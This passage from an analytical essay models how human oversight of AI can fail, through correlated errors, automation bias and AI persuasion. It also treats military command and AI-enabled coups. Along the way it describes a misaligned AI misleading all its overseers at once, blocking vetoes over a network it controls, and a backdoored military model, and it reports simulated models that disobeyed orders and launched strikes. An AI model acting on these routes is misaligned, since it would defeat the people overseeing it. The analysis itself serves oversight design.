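Vetoes protect so well because the AI has to get past every person who holds one. In other situations it has to get past only one of several posts. Weapons release, data-centre security, control of the power grid and the laboratory's release decision might each be enough for a catastrophe. If each of these four posts falls with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one falls is

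1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

Each of these officials is much more reliable than the reviewers in the first example, yet the risk is eight times that of the three vetoes. With 40 such posts, the risk would be 87%, and getting it back to 18.5% would require each post to fail only about once in 200 attempts. Leaving some of the posts empty wouldn't help, because the AI would succeed whenever it targeted a critical decision that nobody guards. Adding a second person with a veto at each post would cut the risk across all four to about 1% if the two err independently, because the probability of both failing would be 0.0025.

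### When the same thing misleads everyone

People may not err independently. Suppose that with probability 0.1 something misleads everyone together, such as a forged test report, and that otherwise each person errs independently with probability 0.2. Each person's error rate is the same as before:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Anyone who tested the reviewers one at a time would see no difference. But three vetoes now fail with probability

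0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.107

which is five times the earlier figure, and a thousand vetoes still fail with probability 0.1. This floor decides how much extra people are worth. A second veto cuts the risk from 0.28 to 0.136, and a third cuts it to 0.107. Everyone added after that, however many they are, removes less than one percentage point. Halving the chance of the common cause would bring the risk with three vetoes down to 0.058.

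A mediocre reviewer with separate evidence can therefore reduce the risk more than a good one who relies on the same evidence as everyone else. Suppose the third veto goes to an outsider who is unaffected by the common cause but wrongly passes 40% of harmful acts. The risk falls to 0.4 × 0.136, or about 0.054, half the risk with the third colleague. Even an outsider who passed 70% of harmful acts would reduce the risk slightly more than that colleague.

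Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about technical methods for making AI safe. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated. They argue that research should often favour methods whose failures are less correlated over methods that fail less often. They also compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively find that the techniques share many failure modes.

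The floor of 0.1 holds only if the common cause fools everyone. If each person has a one in ten chance of not being fooled, three people with vetoes all fail to stop the act about 8% of the time, and thirty people with vetoes only 0.4%. A majority vote in a large group still fails about 10% of the time, because most voters are fooled when the common cause occurs. This is a strong argument for breadth, since a larger and more varied group is more likely to include somebody who isn't fooled. But that person needs the power to stop the act alone, or at least to make others look again.

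Nuclear engineers measure common-cause failure from records of real equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes estimates made for the American nuclear regulator. The main measure, the alpha factor, is the share of all failure events in a group of redundant parts in which a given number fail together from one cause. For one type of pump failure, the alpha factor for two pumps failing together is about 1.1%. Among failures caused by the environment, such as debris or extreme temperatures, it is about 3.5%. The alpha factor for two of the invented reviewers would be about 24%, so the example assumes reviewers much less independent than these pumps.

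That assumption may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The regulator's database recorded 164 common-cause events between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020, and Ma and colleagues say this drop will make future estimates harder. Nobody has comparable records of officials misled by an AI. A misaligned AI would also have a reason to look for ways to fool all of its overseers at once, whereas nothing is trying to make pumps fail together.

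### Good actions that people refuse

People also refuse actions that they should have approved. If each of three people wrongly refuses a good action with probability 0.05, and any one refusal is enough to stop it, the share of good actions they block is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

Adding vetoes always raises the chance of a wrongful refusal, so each rule has to be judged on both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. The table uses the same invented error rates throughout and assumes that wrongful refusals are independent.

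| Rule | Harmful acts passed, independent errors | Harmful acts passed, with the common cause | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three can approve | 63% | 54% | 0.01% |
| One person decides | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 14% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Four of five must approve | 2.4% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| All three must approve | 2.2% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| All of 1,000 must approve | Almost none | 10% | Almost all |

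Requiring four approvals out of five protects nearly as well as giving each of three people a veto and blocks only about a sixth as many good actions, but it takes two more people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which studies combined human and machine decisions, cites Christensen and Knudsen's more general finding that structures between the extremes can balance the two errors in ways that neither extreme can, as long as the organisation consults more decision-makers.

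The last row of the table matters for the citizen panels discussed earlier. If each of 300 members had a veto and wrongly refused one good action in twenty, hardly any good action would go ahead. A panel of that size therefore has to vote by majority or something close to it, which means a few members who see through a deception can be outvoted.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave this trade-off its standard form. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of choosing projects. In a hierarchy, a second bureau examines only the projects that the first has accepted, so both must accept. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and either can take up a project that the other has turned down. If each accepts a given project with probability *p*, then

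hierarchy accepts with probability *p*²

polyarchy accepts with probability *p*(2 − *p*)

The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two formulas differ by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the probability that the two reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the choice therefore depends on whether a project that only one reviewer approves is worth accepting.

Let *g* be the proportion of actions that are good, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a harmful one. Reviewers accept good actions with probability *p*₁ and harmful ones with probability *p*₂. The hierarchy does better when

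(1 − *g*) × *L* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) > *g* × *G* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)

In the running example *p*₁ is 0.95 and *p*₂ is 0.28, so two independent reviewers disagree about 9.5% of good actions and 40% of harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the hierarchy is better when the loss from a harmful action is more than about 235 times the gain from a good one. The same threshold applies to giving a second person a veto over decisions that one person now makes alone. With the common cause from the earlier example, the second reviewer catches fewer of the first one's mistakes, and the threshold rises to about 330. These figures leave out the second reviewer's salary.

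Releasing a dangerous model or launching a strike by mistake would easily pass such a threshold, but an ordinary decision about an aid application probably would not. So the theory supports using vetoes on critical decisions, as the shared-authority strategy does, provided someone can tell which decisions are critical.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extend the analysis to committees, working out how large they should be and how much agreement they should require. According to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), Felipe Csaszar tested the 1986 article's predictions on mutual funds in 2012 and found the expected trade-off between buying bad stocks and missing good ones. Stock-picking is very different from catching a deceptive AI, but it does involve people making errors under pressure.

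The formulas so far assume that people keep the same standards whatever the arrangement. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, those in a polyarchy become stricter, because nobody will recheck what they accept and another bureau has already rejected many of the projects they see. Reviewers in a hierarchy can be more lenient because another bureau also checks each project. This leniency can cancel the benefit of the second check. If having a partner made each reviewer pass 53% of harmful acts instead of 28%, the pair together would still pass about 28%, the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

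The political scientist Scott Sagan made a related argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Adding guards might reduce security because a shared fault can defeat them all, because each guard leaves the work to the others, or because managers who feel safer take more risks. Each extra guard is also one more person who could help a thief from inside, and the formula for separate posts applies to that danger. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The simulation shows that extra guards can backfire under its assumptions, but not how often they do in practice.

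### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for involving many people is the 1785 jury theorem of the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet. It applies to a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states its two conditions in modern terms. Under the competence condition, every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half. Under the independence condition, knowing whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, when each voter is right 72% of the time, a majority of five is right 86% of the time and a majority of 25 about 99%.

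The competence condition is likely to fail in the cases that matter most here, because an AI that hides its aims would try to make a harmful act look safe and might fool more than half of the people who check it. If each person independently passes the act with probability 0.6, a majority of five passes it 68% of the time, and larger groups pass it even more often. If three people each had a veto, the act would pass only 22% of the time, because any one of them could block it.

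Adding voters can also make majority decisions worse if the new voters are less able than the existing ones. Suppose an expert approves 10% of harmful acts, and two citizens who each approve 40% join her. If the three decide by majority, they approve 21%, about twice the expert's rate alone. If each has a veto, they approve 1.6%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold without evidence that the voters are competent. Using a large citizen panel for a technical question, such as whether a model is safe, would therefore require evidence that its members do better than chance.

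Voters who cast secret ballots and never meet may still not be independent, because they may have read the same report, learned the same methods or trusted the same witness. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. If you knew that the accused was innocent and that the first ten jurors had voted to convict, you would expect the eleventh to convict as well, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading.

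Dietrich and List prove that when all jurors rely on the same evidence, the jury's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows, however skilled the jurors are. Adding jurors corrects mistakes in reading the evidence but not faults in the evidence itself. If test reports on new models are misleading one time in ten, a panel of 300 people relying on them will still be wrong about one time in ten.

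Not all dependence has this effect. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) reviews models in which voters follow an opinion leader. Suppose the leader is wrong, and each voter copies the leader with probability *r* and otherwise judges alone, with a 72% chance of being right. Each voter is then right with probability 0.72 × (1 − *r*). The majority of a large group will overrule the leader if this exceeds one half, so *r* must be below about 0.31. Above that level, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, and adding voters no longer helps. If the leader is an AI that everyone consults, the value of a large group may depend on how often its members simply accept what the AI tells them.

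A more general result covers voters whose judgements are correlated to any degree. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show that the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

Here *p* is the probability that one voter is right, ρ is the correlation between the scores that underlie their votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. With *p* = 0.72, the limit is about 10% if ρ = 0.2 and about 20% if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, even a very large committee would remove less than a third of a single voter's 28% error rate.

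Li and Hai also measured such correlations, but among AI systems rather than people. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model were often almost perfectly correlated, so taking a majority of three such answers barely helped. A country that replaced its human reviewers with a panel of AI models might therefore gain much less than the panel's size suggests. In the same experiment, choosing the number of required approvals based on how harmful each kind of error is gave about four fifths of the improvement over simple majority voting, and accounting for the correlations gave the rest.

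Large groups keep some advantage under more realistic conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". This version assumes that voters are independent once their shared circumstances are taken into account, and that those circumstances help them more often than mislead them. The second assumption would be in doubt if an AI could choose when to deceive people.

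### Single points of failure in each strategy

In the concentrated strategy, each official who decides alone is a single point of failure if the decisions at that post are enough to cause a catastrophe. Advisers may make the official less likely to err, but the official remains a single point of failure. Common causes of failure can lower the chance that at least one official fails. If four officials each fail with probability 0.05, that chance is 18.5% if they fail independently but only 5% if they always fail together. However, four failures at once may do much more damage than one.

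No single case worker is a single point of failure against harm that has to spread through many offices. Suppose a misaligned system mistreats families in 100 districts, and the staff in each district notice and report it with probability 0.1. If they act independently, the chance of at least one report is above 99.99%. If there is a 10% chance that the AI's summaries hide the pattern from everybody, it falls to about 90%. A report also helps only if someone withdraws the system. If the one office that can do so wrongly dismisses the alarm with probability 0.28, the harm continues in about 35% of cases:

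1 − 0.9 × 0.72 ≈ 0.35

The broad strategy's single points of failure are therefore the shared summaries and the office that receives the alarms. Relying on many people is also a weakness when one careless decision is enough to cause harm. The open-source maintainer in the July 2026 case rejected the harmful code, but if an AI tried 100 such maintainers and each had a 5% chance of accepting it, at least one almost certainly would.

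Sharing authority over a decision keeps any one official from being a single point of failure. If three people hold a veto on each of the four critical decisions, and each person independently passes a harmful act with probability 0.28, the chance that a harmful act gets through somewhere is about 8.5%. With only one such person per decision, it is 73%. If a common cause misleads all twelve people with probability 0.1, and they otherwise err independently with probability 0.2, the risk is about 13%, mostly from the common cause. The evidence they share is then a single point of failure, and so is anyone who can act without asking for their consent or declare that it isn't needed.

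A veto also has to reach whoever is about to act. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring both of two units to approve is equivalent to letting either one veto, as long as coordination takes no resources. In practice, an organisation that needs approvals must wait for them, while one that proceeds unless somebody objects depends on the objection getting through. If the laboratory's computers release a model by default, and the regulator's refusal travels over a network that the AI controls, the AI can block any number of vetoes.

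## Whether people still judge independently when they rely on the same AI

A million people taking part in decisions add little protection against a misaligned AI if they all ask that AI what to do. Critics of keeping humans in roles throughout society can therefore argue that it adds people without adding independent judgement. Defenders can reply that a small group of experts may protect no better, because the experts probably use the same AI, and a misaligned system would have only a few people to persuade.

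People can stop judging independently even if they never meet. They may all use one company's model, or models from different companies that make the same mistakes. A persuasive AI may also lead people who started with different views to the same conclusion. Any of these could be the common cause that keeps the risk from falling as more people join.

### How many people use the same company's model

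Three companies are often said to account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through an API, the connection that lets a firm's own software call a model. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies that already use AI, asking how much of their AI work ran on each model. It then weighted the answers by scale and compared them with published financial figures. The shares approximate spending in late 2025. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first.

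Menlo does not seem to have updated the figure since. Menlo Ventures (2025) had earlier put the same three companies' share at 77% in mid-2025, but it measured usage instead of spending, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. A survey by another investment firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The surveys differ on which company leads, but a few companies dominate the market in both.

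Suppose a million people in the automating country vote on a harmful act, and that they divide among suppliers as Menlo estimates. The largest supplier's model misleads all 400,000 of its users, and everyone else wrongly approves the act with probability 0.2. The share who approve is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52

The act wins a majority even though most voters used another company's model or none. If the misleading model came from the company with 27% of the market, only about 42% of voters would approve and the act would fail. In this example, one company can swing the vote once its share passes 37.5%.

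National market shares may also make people look more independent than they are. If the welfare ministry buys one model for all its offices, that model's share of welfare decisions is 100%, even if banks use other models. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. But a company that writes code with one model and answers customers with another still relies on only one model for each decision.

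A small group can be kept from relying on the same AI. For example, the government could require three officials with vetoes to use AI from three different suppliers, or forbid one of them to use AI at all. Such a rule would be much harder to enforce for a million people, most of whom use whatever AI their employer has bought.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Using several suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that different models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the comparison to more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options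 would agree a third of the time.

The correlation was higher between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. This is a problem for a government that wants two good models to check each other, because the best models may be the most likely to share a mistake. Li and Hai's 2026 measurements also suggest that models share mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.6 between model families.

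All these measurements concern ordinary errors, and two models can share a false belief about chemistry without sharing a hidden aim. If one company's model lied to officials about a release, another company's model might well expose the lie. No one knows how often models from different companies would share hidden aims, but some overlap is plausible because the companies train on similar data with similar methods. A misaligned model might also hide harm where it expects other models to make mistakes, and a second model would then miss the harm even if it had no bad aims.

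### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a single shared model is harmless if people notice when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people do notice in three experiments at the Wharton School, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

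Participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, those who consulted it when it was wrong followed its advice about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence by 12 percentage points, although it was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

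| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, with rewards and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which people had access to the chatbot but did not use it. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it at most once, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether the chatbot was right. This supports the earlier argument that a large group is likely to include somebody who isn't fooled. But these people could see the whole puzzle. A case worker who sees only an AI's summary of a file can't ignore the AI in the same way.

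People also correct a chatbot's mistakes less often when they have little time. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer corrected it about 20% of the time. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they did so only 6% of the time, while rewards and feedback raised the figure to 37%. A few officials with days for each decision are therefore likely to do better than thousands who must clear a queue. Shaw cautions, in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments are a clean demonstration but don't fully describe how people use AI.

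AI advice may also make people less willing to admit doubt. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. An official who is unsure can say so and pass the case to someone else, but has no reason to after adopting the AI's certainty.

Professional experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The study did not include laypeople, so it shows the effect of experience only among people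 who already know the task well.

If these rates applied to oversight, and people who saw the same wrong suggestion otherwise erred independently, three of the most experienced reviewers, each with a veto, would all accept it about 16% of the time. It would take nine of the least experienced to do better. A majority vote would work poorly for either group, because even the most experienced were wrong more often than right after seeing a wrong suggestion. Vetoes would probably work less well in practice, since a suggestion that misleads one expert is more likely to mislead the next.

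### Persuasion of experts and crowds

An AI with hidden aims could argue with people who didn't accept its advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models are. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with an AI moved them about 13 points towards the proposal. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people about 8 points, although they had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes.

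The AI also increased charitable donations. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

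Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. They did not test auditors, so their results don't show how much an AI could change an expert's mind. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

The voting rule would affect how much damage such persuasion could do. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with at most 34% after talking to any of the groups of human persuaders. Suppose that a 300-member citizen panel decides by majority vote whether to release a model, 80% of members oppose the release, and an AI talks to every member. If it converts 48% of the opponents and no supporter changes sides, opposition falls to 42% and the release goes ahead. Human lobbyists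 who converted 34% would leave 53% opposed, enough to block it. Now suppose that the decision belongs to three officials who all oppose the release and can each veto it. The AI would have to convert all three, which would happen about 11% of the time if it converted each independently at the same 48% rate.

An AI can hold hundreds of conversations at once, so persuading 300 people may not be much harder for it than persuading three. The practical barrier is gaining access to them. Permanent officials lack the protection of being chosen at random, but a government can screen their messages and restrict their contact with AI. Once a citizen panel has been drawn, organisers could keep its members away from outside contact, as courts sometimes do with jurors, but no government could shield a million people in their ordinary jobs this way.

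The AI's effect on participants' attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. A waiting period between the last contact with an AI and the vote could therefore help, although the study did not establish how quickly the effect fades in the first weeks. People who use the same AI every day at work would not get such a break.

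### What ordinary conversations look like

Researchers create the situations in which an AI misleads people in experiments, so the results cannot show how often this happens in normal use. *Who's in Charge?*, whose authors include Anthropic researchers, rated 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

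These rates suggest that Claude does not routinely mislead its users, particularly in technical work. But a Claude model did the rating, so the study could share the model's blind spots. The model also had access only to the conversations, and a transcript might show nothing wrong if an AI left one fact out of an otherwise accurate summary.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with what they already thought. This is harmful, but people whose existing opinions are confirmed may still make different mistakes from one another. A misaligned AI would do more damage by steering them all towards the same mistake, a common-cause failure that would defeat a large group. A study that rates conversations one at a time is poorly suited to finding this.

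Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A government that relied on user complaints could therefore take a long time to discover that a model was misleading people. Training models on user approval may make the problem worse.

### Ways to keep judgements separate

One common proposal is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with just showing them the AI's answer and an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

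Having people commit to an answer before they consult an AI is not enough to keep their judgment independent if they can change the answer afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. When nobody told participants the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. An assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

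A stronger version would count the first answer as the vote. At the least, an organiser could keep both answers and investigate if many people changed theirs in the same direction after consulting the AI. That would work at least as well for 300 people as for three, because the shift would be easier to see in the larger group. But a first answer is useful only if people have some basis for it. The questions Jones and colleagues used were so hard that people in a preliminary test answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A citizen panel asked to judge a model's safety without help might do no better.

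Showing people the right answers afterwards had a large effect. Participants who got this feedback followed the unhelpful assistant only 21% of the time and the helpful one 67%. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, rewards and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Even then, people were less accurate with a wrong AI than with no AI.

Feedback has a serious weakness against undetected misalignment, because it teaches people to trust an AI that behaves well until the decisive case. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had an assistant that was right in four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. It moved their confidence about 46 points towards the false answer. Only 24 people had this assistant, and the fifth question was the one each had been least sure about, so the size of the effect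 is uncertain. But a release decision is also likely to involve a hard question and an AI that has earned people's trust on easier ones.

Organisers could also restrict how the AI presents its case. Jones and colleagues found that a bare statement of the answer was much less persuasive than a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, limiting the AI to human speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by roughly a third. These limits are easy to impose on groups of any size, though they would also make an honest AI less useful.

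People can also look at evidence that no AI has selected or summarised. Suppose the welfare ministry's AI mistreats one applicant in 100, and a case worker who reads the original file recognises the mistake 72% of the time. If case workers read 300 randomly chosen files in full, the chance that they find at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.72)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.89

At an hour per file, this would take 300 of the country's 20 million hours of oversight. It works only if the AI can't alter the original files or predict which ones people will read, and if someone takes what they find seriously. The method suits frequent decisions, where a sample reveals a pattern. For a single decision about whether to release a model, the equivalent would be for some of the officials to question the engineers and run tests themselves, using tools the model did not write.

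Small groups are also easier to train. Airline pilots practise in simulators, learn how their automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Lauren Kahn, writing for Perry World House, argues that armed forces may be especially able to provide this kind of training, because they control how their members train and work. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends teaching employees to recognise when they are surrendering their judgement, but Shaw and Nave did not test such teaching. They found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to. A government could consider these traits when selecting a few officials, but a citizen panel selected this way would no longer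 represent the public.

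## What military command shows about single points of failure

In armed forces, a few people can authorise enormous harm, but they depend on thousands of subordinates to carry out their orders. Replacing those subordinates with machines could turn the top posts into single points of failure, even if humans still fill them.

### How disobedience contains a bad order

Torges, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, describes an army as a network that turns broad orders into narrow ones. Headquarters tells a force to take an island, its officers plan routes for particular ships, and people further down choose the targets. This works only because nearly everyone obeys. But people at each level have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal, so if an enemy or a traitor takes over one post, the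 people below it may not follow its orders.

Suppose a corrupted order has to pass through five officers, each with an independent 30% chance of stopping it. It reaches the troops about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If machines that carry out every order replace three of the officers, it gets through 49% of the time (0.7²), and if they replace all five, it always gets through. But officers can also block sound orders by mistake. If each officer blocks 2% of them, about 10% fail with five officers and 4% with two.

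Refusals have sometimes changed history. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him. His troops went in under other officers, and a court sent him to prison. The calculation above assumes that one refusal is final, but Xu's wasn't. Refusal protects people best when a commander can't quickly replace whoever refuses, and a supply of obedient machines would make replacement easy.

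Militaries have begun replacing people with machines at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the "loyal wingman" model, the pilot of one aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or objected. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general instruction, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and directs a swarm by itself. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop automation from continuing up the hierarchy until one person commands a fully automated force.

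The danger would grow well before that point. Suppose whoever controls 40% of a force can defeat the rest. An attacker would need to win over 400 of 1,000 human company commanders, but would need to compromise only two of five machines that each control a fifth of the force. Torges expects militaries to move towards this arrangement without intending to, because machines don't tire or freeze under fire, and a country whose rival automates may feel it has to do the same.

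### Three threats and three safeguards

Torges writes that outside attackers, insiders with legitimate control, and misaligned machines could each exploit such concentration. Nuclear states have long faced a similar problem because a handful of people control their most destructive weapons. Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

*Integrity of command* means the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication and communications that are hard to break into. Many American nuclear weapons, for instance, have locks that open only with a code.

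*Containment* means that losing one post affects only part of the force. In October 2010, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming disrupted launch crews' contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. These were a ninth of the country's land-based missiles, and the fault didn't affect the others or the submarines and bombers.

*Soundness of command* means that somebody checks orders from the top. Either more than one party must agree to commit the force, or subordinates may refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

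The safeguards work differently against each threat. Torges notes that integrity and containment protect against outside attack and misaligned systems. The rest of the table follows from how the safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Outside attacker | Insider with real authority | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Blocks forged orders | Little help, because the orders are genuine | Blocks forged orders, but not a machine that ignores real ones |
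| Containment | Limits how much one hack can reach | Limits an officer who commands one unit, but not someone who commands them all | Limits the damage if units run different models |
| Soundness of command | Helps if the attacker controls only some of the approvers | The main protection | Helps if the machine needs approval to act |

A machine can still carry out an authenticated order wrongly. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but targets friendly forces once a trigger appears. The main protection would then be containing the damage to the affected unit, which would work only if the other units didn't run the same model.

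Machines could also check whether orders are sound. If drones refused plainly illegal commands, an automated army would regain some of the disobedience it had lost. But thousands of drones running the same model would probably judge an order the same way, so they would amount to a single check.

Nobody can yet confirm that such a model would refuse when it should. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that inspecting a model's code and weights, the numbers it learned in training, does not reveal whether it would follow a launch order it had been told to refuse. It also describes simulations in which twelve language models acted as national decision-makers. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and a simulation may not predict what a model would do with real weapons, but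 the tests show that telling a model to refrain is not a reliable safeguard.

Letting machines refuse orders could also be dangerous, since a misaligned system could use that permission to ignore its operators. A country could reduce this risk by allowing a machine to refuse an order to fire but never an order to stop.

### Why commanders resist checks on their own orders

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both keep the force under their control. But checks on the soundness of their orders limit that control, and commanders usually have to agree to such checks.

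The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, from the Arms Control Association, quotes US doctrine that defines nuclear command as authority the president exercises over nuclear operations. To launch a missile, two officers in a launch centre must act together, and normally a second centre must send the same launch command. But the officers check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

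There are respectable reasons for giving one person this authority. Harry Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president partly to keep it from generals, so giving sole authority to an elected leader began as a safeguard. Requiring several people to agree might also prevent a country from responding to an attack in time. The Arms Control Association notes that leaders may have only minutes if they must launch before incoming missiles land, but days or weeks in other cases. When there is more time, requiring a second approval to start a nuclear war would do little harm. A legislature could require it by law even if the commander were reluctant.

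Torges may be too optimistic that commanders will support safeguards that protect their control. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it worried more about delay than about unauthorised use. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, commanders may weaken even this kind of safeguard when it could slow them down.

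### AI-enabled coups

The person at the top may be the one who gives the harmful order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A coup has always needed accomplices, such as soldiers to take the buildings and officials to run the state afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove that need:

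- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup later.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

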